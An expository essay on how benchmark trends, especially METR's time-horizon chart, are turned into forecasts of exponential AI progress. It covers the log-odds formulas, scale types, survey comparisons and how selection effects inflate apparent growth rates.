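# Benchmark trends and the appearance of exponential AI progress

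## From a rising score to a forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Many AI forecasts start with one. The forecaster plots the scores of successive systems against their release dates, fits a curve, and reads off the date when the curve will reach a chosen level. If the score has been growing by a constant percentage per year, its growth is exponential, and that date can be surprisingly soon.

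The best-known chart of this sort comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. It shows that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled every few months. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down. The newspaper compares it to Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip doubled at a steady pace. How well such a chart supports a forecast depends on assumptions that the chart doesn't show.

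### Scores, dates and logarithmic axes

The simplest way to score a model is to give it every task and count the successes. METR researcher David Rein describes the usual pattern in an episode of the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do very poorly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the best ones reach 100%, or a lower ceiling set by errors in the test. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

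Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate because they saturate. A score that goes from 10% to 20% to 40% to 80% has doubled three times and cannot double again. When a harder test replaces the old one, scores start again near zero on different questions, so the two trend lines can't be joined. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes, for example, that a forecaster in 2013 might have guessed the speech-recognition scores of 2015 from the trend, but had no way of anticipating that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

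Suppose a score has no ceiling. A chart of its progress plots the score against release date and usually includes only frontier models, meaning those that, when released, scored higher than every earlier model on that measure. A line through these models can never go down. On an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances represent equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 10 minutes to 100. A quantity that doubles every year looks nearly flat at first on an ordinary chart and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart it forms a straight line, because each doubling adds the same height. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reminds readers that METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a straight line on it means exponential growth.

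The slope of that line gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the quantity doubles. Write $H_0$ for the value at date $t_0$ and $D$ for the doubling time:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{(t-t_0)/D}, \qquad \log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t-t_0}{D}$$

The second equation describes a straight line with slope $1/D$. A line that climbs two doublings a year has a doubling time of six months. To get a date out of it, turn the equation round. The quantity reaches a target $H^*$ at

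$$t^* = t_0 + D \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

In words: count the doublings still to go and multiply by the doubling time.

### METR's time horizon

METR needed a single scale that could cover both GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and models that write whole programs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

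For most of 2026, METR based its published horizons on 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR (2026), 66 of them are "software atomic actions", single decisions that take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to 30 hours. One is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes for a person), another is to work out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples and write a script that does it (56 minutes), and a third is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster (8 hours). The last five, from a collection called RE-Bench, are research-engineering problems that take eight hours each. One is to repair a neural network whose embeddings,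 the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, have been scrambled.

The human times come mostly from contractors with about five years' experience in the relevant field. They get generally the same instructions and the same tools as the AI. METR records their screens, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating one another's times. METR discards failed attempts and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one very slow worker counts for less than in an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues defend discarding the failures because people often gave up for reasons that have nothing to do with models, such as boredom, or because the pay scheme rewarded a quick guess. They concede that discarding them makes long tasks look shorter than they are.

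The procedure has exceptions. METR's own employees timed the seconds-long tasks. The RE-Bench problems have a fixed length of eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one. Most of the longest tasks rely on such estimates, and METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The measured times are rough too. According to METR's analysis, 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

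Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to this decline for each model, and the model's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithms of these horizons against release dates from 2019 to early 2025 and found a nearly straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months.

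### Working out a date

A simplified version of Kwa and colleagues' forecast needs only three numbers. The first is the horizon of the best model at the start of 2025, taken here as one hour (METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, is 60 minutes). The second is the doubling time, seven months. The third is the target, which they set at a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to justify their pay after about that long. Seven doublings turn one hour into 128 hours, so reaching 167 takes about 7.4. At seven months each, that is 52 months, which puts the date in spring 2029. Kwa and colleagues fitted all their models at once and got a central estimate of mid-2029.

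If METR has overestimated every model's time horizon tenfold, the true starting point was six minutes rather than one hour, which adds 3.3 doublings and delays the forecast date by 23 months. If the one-hour start is right but the doubling time is four months instead of seven, the date comes forward by 22 months, to June 2027. A tenfold error in the starting horizon therefore matters about as much as a three-month error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues are surer of the slope than of any single model's horizon, since a suite that contains easy tasks inflates the horizon of every model on the chart.

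Forecasts based on a trend can become outdated within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. At a little under two doublings a year, the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for a faster recent pace and made 24 hours her median forecast. By 5 March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

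The old trend would have given between six and seven hours by that date. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66, which includes that value. Lee concluded that no one could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

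### What a 50% horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. People often misread them as the time the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining small jobs does not lengthen the horizon, because a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

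The 50% is also easy to misread. A model with a two-hour horizon falls somewhere between always solving the same half of two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for anybody who has to rely on the output. He is right that the choice makes models look more capable. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, although they doubled at nearly the same rate.

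A task's length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs to make to METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, though someone who knows the project may need only a few minutes.

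Finally, the figure is imprecise. A January note on the metric's limits (METR, 2026) gives 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its writer, one of the original paper's main authors, says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### Four premises

Kwa and colleagues concluded that if their results carry over to real software work, then within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that now take people a month. Readers went much further. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes a flood of posts whose message is that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, cites a 2025 prediction that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour. Second Thoughts found people taking the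 paper as confirmation that artificial general intelligence was five years away. Sarma and colleagues define that term as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

To get from "this metric has grown exponentially" to "AI will soon do most work", one needs four premises:

1. The scale gives ratios a meaning, so that a doubling is the same kind of step wherever on the axis it happens.
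2. Nobody picked the metric, or the models on the chart, because they rose.
3. The curve that fits the past will continue for as long as the forecast requires.
4. The tasks in the benchmark represent the work that the forecast is about.

Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Working time has a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour, whereas a day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C (in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68° and 50°). It is still an open question whether doubling the working time corresponds to doubling anything in the model. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Rein an example: people who can solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to do so than people who can multiply two-digit numbers take to do a multiplication, yet the equation seems harder. Rein answered that the metric is meant to leave out expertise and measure something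 like the number of actions a task requires, and he called the matter unsettled. METR adds in its January note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

The selection of benchmarks can mislead even when the scale is sound. If three of fifty careful benchmarks rise quickly, the others rise slowly, and only those three become famous, a reader who correctly fits an exponential to the three will still misjudge the field. METR acknowledges in its note that its own work may have a similar bias, because its staff, like most benchmark developers, mainly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two.

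A good fit up to 2025 doesn't establish that the trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues expect that automating AI research could steepen it and that limits on growth in computing power could flatten it, but their published range of dates includes neither possibility. They say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about how closely the tasks resemble real ones.

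The step from software to "most work" looks weakest because of those doubts about resemblance. METR's 228 tasks are scored automatically and involve no colleagues or rivals, and very few penalize a single mistake. Even within one company's research, success depends heavily on the kind of job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' unassisted success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Witkin goes further, arguing that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Even if that is so, the benchmark could still be decent evidence about programming.

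A sceptic who infers from a flat or low score that AI has stalled also needs a meaningful scale, a metric that was not cherry-picked, a trend that persists and tasks that represent the work in question. The following sections test these four premises in that order.

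## How the unit of measurement shapes the curve

Whether a score can show exponential growth depends on what kind of scale it uses. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether second place was a tenth of a second behind first or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which "twice as much" needs in order to be meaningful. Saying that AI progress is speeding up means comparing the sizes of steps, which requires at least an interval scale, while saying that it is exponential requires a ratio scale.

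A percentage score is a ratio scale only for the number of tasks solved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two people who score six and four out of ten on a maths test. The first has 50% more right answers, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is 50% better at mathematics. How much skill a point represents also depends on which problems the test's writers chose. A model that gains 20 percentage points on a set of 300 mathematics problems has solved 60 more of them, and the gain is the same whether those problems are unrelated or all variations on one technique the model has just learned.

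METR's time horizon is expressed in minutes, which form a ratio scale, but METR doesn't measure it directly. It uses a formula to calculate the horizon from observed successes and failures.

### How steady gains become exponential growth

The formula uses log-odds. A model that succeeds three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Even odds give 0, and a success rate of one in four gives −1.1. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper limit. A success rate of 90% gives 2.2, 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9% gives 6.9.

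Take a model with a 50% horizon of $H$ and a task that takes people a time $L$. METR assumes that the model's chance of success, $p$, obeys

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 L)$$

The length slope $b$ is how much the model's log-odds of success fall each time the human length of the task doubles. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

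The same equation yields a horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula, which with $b$ measured per doubling becomes

$$H_p = H \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

In Kwa and colleagues' data, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Putting those ratios into the formula gives length slopes ($b$) between about 0.5 and 0.7, so 0.6 is a reasonable typical value for a single model on METR's software tasks.

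Now suppose that better training adds $g$ log-odds a month at every task length. The tasks don't change, so $L$ stays put, and $\log_2 H$ has to rise by $g/b$ a month. The doubling time is therefore

$$D = \frac{b}{g}$$

The horizon grows exponentially even though the log-odds rise by the same amount every month. In the following invented example, $b = 0.6$ and $g = 0.1$, so the horizon doubles every six months.

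| Year | Log-odds on a one-hour task | Success on that task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.4 | 8% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | −1.2 | 23% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 3 | 1.2 | 77% | 4 hours |
| 4 | 2.4 | 92% | 16 hours |
| 5 | 3.6 | 97% | 64 hours |

The percentages form an S-curve. People can describe the same model with correct arithmetic and still reach different conclusions about its progress. Those who follow only the one-hour task will report that progress was fastest around year two and has nearly stopped by year five, while those who follow the horizon will report that it quadruples every year with no sign of slowing.

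The doubling time $D$ is short if $g$ is large, meaning the model is improving fast. But it is also short if $b$ is small, meaning that length has little to do with whether the model succeeds. A reader can't tell from the doubling time alone which of the two is responsible.

### A survey with two speeds

A large survey of workers provides a real example of a very small $b$. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to find tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to turn these into short written assignments. Their results cover 6,648 tasks from 22 occupational groups, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

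Five of the models answered each assignment in at most 700 words. An American worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the five answers from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the assignment would take a person. The worker did not know that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more means a manager could use the answer without edits. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or more.

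In the spring of 2024, frontier models met this standard about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they had passed 70%. At that rate, failures halve every two to three years, which is fast but not startling. Mertens and colleagues then used the same fitted curves to estimate how long a task models can do at a fixed success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months, much faster than the seven months Kwa and colleagues found for software.

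The formula for $D$ shows how both can be true. In their regression, frontier models gain 0.411 log-odds a year, or 0.034 a month, while a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.308. Ten is 3.32 doublings, so the length slope is 0.093 per doubling, and dividing that by 0.034 gives a $D$ of 2.7 months. Because success falls so slowly with length, a slight improvement at every length moves the 50% point a long way along the axis. At the start of the period, the fitted success rate was 67% on six-minute assignments and 44% on five-day assignments, which are 1,200 times as long. With a length slope of 0.6, a model with a 67% success rate on the six-minute assignments would succeed on less than 1% of the five-day ones.

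With a slope of 0.6 and the same yearly gain, the formula gives a doubling time of 17 or 18 months. When Mertens and colleagues refit METR's data, they get a gentler slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.33 per doubling, which gives nine or ten months. Their slope may be gentler because they fitted a single curve to models of very different strength, which would flatten it. The same rate of improvement can therefore appear as a doubling time of 3, 10 or 18 months, depending on how strongly task length affects success. One could also track the odds of success. A yearly gain of 0.411 log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.5, so they also grow exponentially, doubling every 20 months.

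Comparing the two domains by doubling time gets their order wrong, if speed means improvement on a given task. Kwa and colleagues' seven-month doubling, at a length slope of 0.6, corresponds to a gain of about 1.0 log-odds a year. Models were therefore improving about two and a half times as fast on METR's software tasks as on the workplace assignments, even though their horizon on the software tasks took more than twice as long to double. (The years covered differ, so the ratio is rough.)

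The horizons are odder than the doubling times. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models together is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

with $T$ in minutes. Only minutes fit their averages: at the median length of 2.75 hours the formula gives 60%, whereas with $T$ in hours it would give 71%. The right-hand side reaches zero at about 6,000 minutes. Taken at face value, then, a middling language model of those years had a 50% horizon of 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. METR's figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% success the pooled curve gives a horizon of under three seconds.

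Small changes to the analysis can change these numbers greatly. When Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between occupations, the slope falls from 0.27 to 0.17 per tenfold increase in task length. If the curve still passes through the same point at the median length, the 50% horizon rises from 100 hours to about 800. Extrapolation produces even more extreme horizons. Their regression for frontier models implies that AI will succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, which is at least debatable, but the same equation puts the 50% horizon at the start of 2030 at 110,000 years of round-the-clock work.

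Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, because an almost flat curve that moves up very slightly would give an extremely short doubling time while automating next to nothing. The problem appears in their own results, where a stricter standard makes progress look slower when measured by failure rate but faster when measured by task length. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the failure rate halves every 2.3 to 3.1 years and the task length doubles every 2.4 months. For answers better than an average worker's, the failure rate halves every 3.2 to 4.5 years and the task length doubles every 1.6 months.

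In about half of the 22 groups, the slope for task length was not distinguishable from zero. Models succeeded on 49.8% of legal assignments and did no worse on long ones than on short ones, so the 50% horizon for legal work could be almost any length. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports the same problem for questions about videos, where the time humans took was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed.

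This slope is much flatter than METR's. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten it, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds and theirs doesn't, but leaving out the shortest tasks only reduces METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in task time. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer.

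The survey's format is another possible explanation. Each assignment is about 150 words long, contains all the necessary information, and asks for a short written reply. As Mertens and colleagues acknowledge, it can't require anyone to open files, navigate a program or go back and forth with colleagues. A week-long task reduced to 150 words has probably lost much of what makes it hard. If so, task length matters more in real jobs than in the survey, which is another reason the 2.7 months are too short.

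The length slope also determines how suddenly AI masters a given task. When the slope is steep, a small improvement can take a model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. When it is flat, success rates increase gradually on both short and long tasks, like a rising tide. The difference is one of degree. At METR's slope and a seven-month doubling time, success on a given task takes nearly four years to go from 12% to 88%. At the survey's pace, it would take almost ten years.

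In 2022 several groups reported that language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring may be partly responsible for these jumps. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right to earn any credit. If its accuracy on each digit goes from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so the score rises faster even though the improvement on each digit is slowing down.

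### Does the method guarantee an exponential?

Some critics suspect that METR's trend is a product of the formula. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), LessWrong user shash42 argues that the trend comes out "almost tautologically". If one assumes a logistic curve, shash42 writes, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend.

Lewis compared METR's time horizons with the plain percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes, and found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. This is because the tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, or roughly 17 doublings, and are spread fairly evenly across those doublings. Each time the horizon doubles, another seventeenth of the suite, or about 6%, comes within reach. Exponential growth in the horizon and steady growth in the percentage of tasks completed are therefore two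 descriptions of the same result. If METR had published percentages, its chart would show a roughly straight line that gets steeper in 2024.

But the formula doesn't make the score grow steadily. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it takes no account of release dates. If developers had added half as many points a year, the doubling time would have been twice as long, and if they had added none, the line would be flat. The formula also doesn't make a task's length in human time predict success. Length predicts success on METR's software tasks but not on the legal assignments. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* checked whether METR's seconds-long tasks create the relationship, and found nearly the same slope without them. Length still explained about half of the variation in success.

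Converting scores to minutes even has an advantage over using the raw percentages. If METR added a hundred more one-minute tasks of the usual difficulty, every model's percentage would change, but its time horizon should not. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, which shouldn't depend on how many tasks are shorter or longer.

In practice the horizons do shift, because METR describes each model with a single slope. When Lewis edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks. A measure that can fall when a model does better is flawed, and the most likely cause is the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty across the whole range from one second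 to 30 hours.

### From 2 minutes to 30

METR's formula assumes that going from 3 to 6 minutes adds exactly as much difficulty as going from 3 to 6 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a curve fitted to the data, using the same curve for all 26 models and requiring that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

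They also built a fuller version using item-response theory, the statistics behind standardized exams. It infers each task's difficulty from which models solved it. The time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty, but a task can be harder or easier than its length suggests, and related tasks can deviate in the same direction. This version also accounts for a model's repeated attempts at one task tending to end the same way, so eight attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

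A flexible curve always fits known data better than a straight line, so a fair comparison has to test them on data that wasn't used to fit them. The tasks fall into 79 families of related problems, which Nguyen and Fithian divided into five groups. They fitted each version to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their versions beat a straight line with one slope shared by all the models on all 12. That straight line had beaten METR's original method on 11. The improvement comes mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models it is too small to distinguish from chance.

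The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten and cover the same distance on METR's chart. For several models of the GPT-4 era, the corrected horizon differs substantially from METR's estimate, and in some cases it lies outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

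The correction doesn't spoil METR's trend, because METR's straight-line fit ends up measuring general ability at this set of tasks. The fit uses a model's results on every task, and most of the tasks lie outside the flat stretch. The fuller version also gives each model an ability score in log-odds, which doesn't involve minutes. After Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched these scores to match METR's axis, the scores agreed almost perfectly with METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. The labels on METR's axis give this ability in minutes, and they are off between 2 and 30 minutes.

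The match supports the shape of METR's trend, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but not the doubling time, because the scale used for the stretching came from METR's minutes. On the ability scale, the models improve by roughly equal steps, which become doublings only when converted into the time humans take to do the tasks.

The longest tasks in this METR suite take people 30 hours, and no one knows how the conversion behaves beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, horizons will rise sharply even if the models change little. If they are far harder, horizons will stall even as the models keep improving.

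### Does capability have a unit?

Lewis argues that even a perfect conversion into minutes would not be enough to show how much better a model has become. The score also has to reflect the thing tested, and the thing tested has to reflect what people care about. If either connection is loose, the score can still be used to rank models, but not to say that one is "twice as capable" as another. For example, a stopwatch measures running speed very well, and faster runners make better footballers, other things being equal, but a winger who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer.

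Log-odds have an exact meaning in games. Chess ratings are based on them, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. The odds of winning are more or less what people mean by being good at chess, but this isn't true of most work. A model that beats another in 999 programming contests out of 1,000 has odds of about a thousand to one, but that doesn't mean it is a thousand times better at programming.

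Lewis suspects that the horizon's exponential growth comes from the human times used to measure it, because the time people need for a task may itself grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. An adult recalls a multiplication table in a second or so. A question from a doctoral exam in mathematics might take the same adult weeks with the textbooks and a doctoral student an afternoon, but few would say that the student is dozens of times better at mathematics. Lewis cites psychological research on how long people take to answer test questions, which finds that times vary by multiples rather than fixed amounts and that more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. METR's own comparison fits this pattern, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

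If Lewis is right, a model that moves on to harder tasks at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing horizon, and so would a child going through school. The logarithm of the horizon would then be the better measure of ability, and it grows in a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a scale built from log-odds, shows much the same straight line. Lewis thinks the two charts show the same trend on different axes. He doesn't think the index has the true axis either, because the spacing of its units depends on the statistical curve its designers chose.

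To support this, he gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, an increase of 426. If minutes measured capability, this one minor update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any exponential has this property, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together. The example makes it hard to defend minutes or hours as a measure of how clever a model is.

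This objection does less damage to the forecasts. Kwa and colleagues asked when models would complete software tasks that take people a month. Their forecast depends on the trend continuing until it reaches that length, and on tasks outside the suite resembling those in it. It doesn't depend on whether a model with a two-month horizon is twice as capable as one with a one-month horizon. The objection matters more when someone uses the hours to support a general claim, such as that AI gained more capability in the past year than in all the years before.

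Defenders of the horizon can also argue that human time means something outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian consider the central idea of METR's chart to be that it ties an abstract ability score to a unit anyone understands. The Epoch index has no such tie, which lets it absorb many more benchmarks, but nobody can say what 150 points on it amount to. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original authors describes the horizon in terms of how much serial human labour an AI can replace, meaning work in which each step has to wait for the one before. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a ratio of hours has an economic meaning even if it has no psychological one. Lewis accepts the point about pay and concedes that the choice between hours and their logarithm is partly a matter of taste.

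He doubts that time horizons have much economic meaning. By his account, horizons rose about fivefold in 2025 and 2026, from about one hour to about five, while the effect of AI on software developers' speed in METR's studies went only from 20% slower to perhaps 20% faster, and the second figure has many caveats. He prefers to look at quantities that matter in themselves, such as revenue, employment or the number of security incidents, even though they respond late and have many causes.

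Nguyen and Fithian propose an easier remedy that keeps the time horizon. They plot it alongside each model's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. When the lines for two lengths are close together, as they are for 4 and 15 minutes, a rise in the horizon from one length to the other reflects only a small improvement in the success rate. Readers could not have inferred that the success rate in Mertens and colleagues' study rose from about 60% to a little over 70% if the paper had reported only a doubling time of 2.7 months.

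## How selection inflates a growth rate

A chart can use a sound unit and still mislead if someone chose it because it was steep. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when people choose the cases they examine for a reason connected with the result. Someone who interviewed only lottery winners would conclude that tickets are an excellent investment. With AI benchmarks, people make choices of this kind at five points:

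1. Designers write tests of things that models can't do yet but may do soon.
2. Users drop tests whose scores have stopped moving.
3. Developers train for particular tests and publish the results that suit them.
4. Charts keep only the models that set a record.
5. Commentators quote the steepest chart.

### The fastest of ten benchmarks

The effect of quoting the steepest chart is the easiest to calculate. In a simple example, ten benchmarks measure ten kinds of work, and the score on each doubles at its own steady rate. The true rates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of one doubling a year and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of them lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Each published rate is an estimate from a limited set of tasks and models, so it contains an error. The errors are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

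The variances of independent quantities add, so the published rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. On average, the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The fastest of the ten benchmarks should therefore have a published rate of about $1 + 1.54 \times 0.71 \approx 2.1$ doublings a year.

It came first partly because it really does grow fast and partly because its error happened to be large and positive. If $\mu$ is the average true rate, $\tau$ the spread of the true rates, $\sigma$ the size of the error and $r$ the published rate, the best guess at the true rate is

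$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(r-\mu)$$

When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of the benchmark's lead over the average is real and its true rate is about 1.5.

| | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest benchmark, as published | 2.1 | 5.7 months | 77-fold |
| Fastest benchmark, true rate | 1.5 | 7.8 months | 25-fold |
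| Average of the whole field | 1.0 | 12 months | 8-fold |

The drop from 2.1 to 1.5 is due to noise. Testing the same kind of work again with new tasks and new models would reveal it, because the new results wouldn't share the original luck. The drop from 1.5 to 1 occurs because the chosen benchmark isn't representative, and retesting can't remove it. Perfect measurement would widen this second gap, because the commentator would then pick the benchmark that truly grows fastest, whose expected rate is about 1.8. All of that growth would be real, but it would still be a poor guide to the other nine benchmarks.

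Both errors grow with the number of charts to choose from. The fastest of three benchmarks should show about 1.6 doublings a year, and the fastest of fifty about 2.6. Real rates also vary more than these invented ones. When METR compared several domains, doubling times ranged from about three months (4 doublings a year) for a mathematics contest to about 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) for Tesla's driving software.

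The right figure is 1.5 for a forecast about the kind of work in the fastest benchmark, and 1 for a forecast about work in general.

### Records rise even when ability doesn't

Most trend lines, including METR's, are fitted only to frontier models. Suppose a dozen companies release models that all have a true time horizon of exactly one hour. METR says in its January note that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The first model's measured horizon will typically be one hour, the best of the first four 86 minutes, the best of ten 102 minutes, and the best of twenty 115 minutes. A chart of record-holders would show steady improvement even though the models were all equally capable, and it would leave out the lower-scoring models that would have made this apparent.

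Some real records have margins this small. In Epoch AI's table for its Capabilities Index, GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus took the record, scoring 126.5 points to GPT-4's 126.2. Each score has a 90% confidence interval more than six points wide. METR likewise sees little sense in caring whether a new model on its own chart is just below the frontier or 10% above it.

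But noise alone can't sustain this growth. If ten of those identical models come out each year, the record gains about 0.8 doublings in the first year and less than 0.2 in the second. After a hundred models, it has risen by only 1.25 doublings. METR is unsure whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, but even if it was three seconds, METR's trend spans almost 14 doublings from there to Claude Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours.

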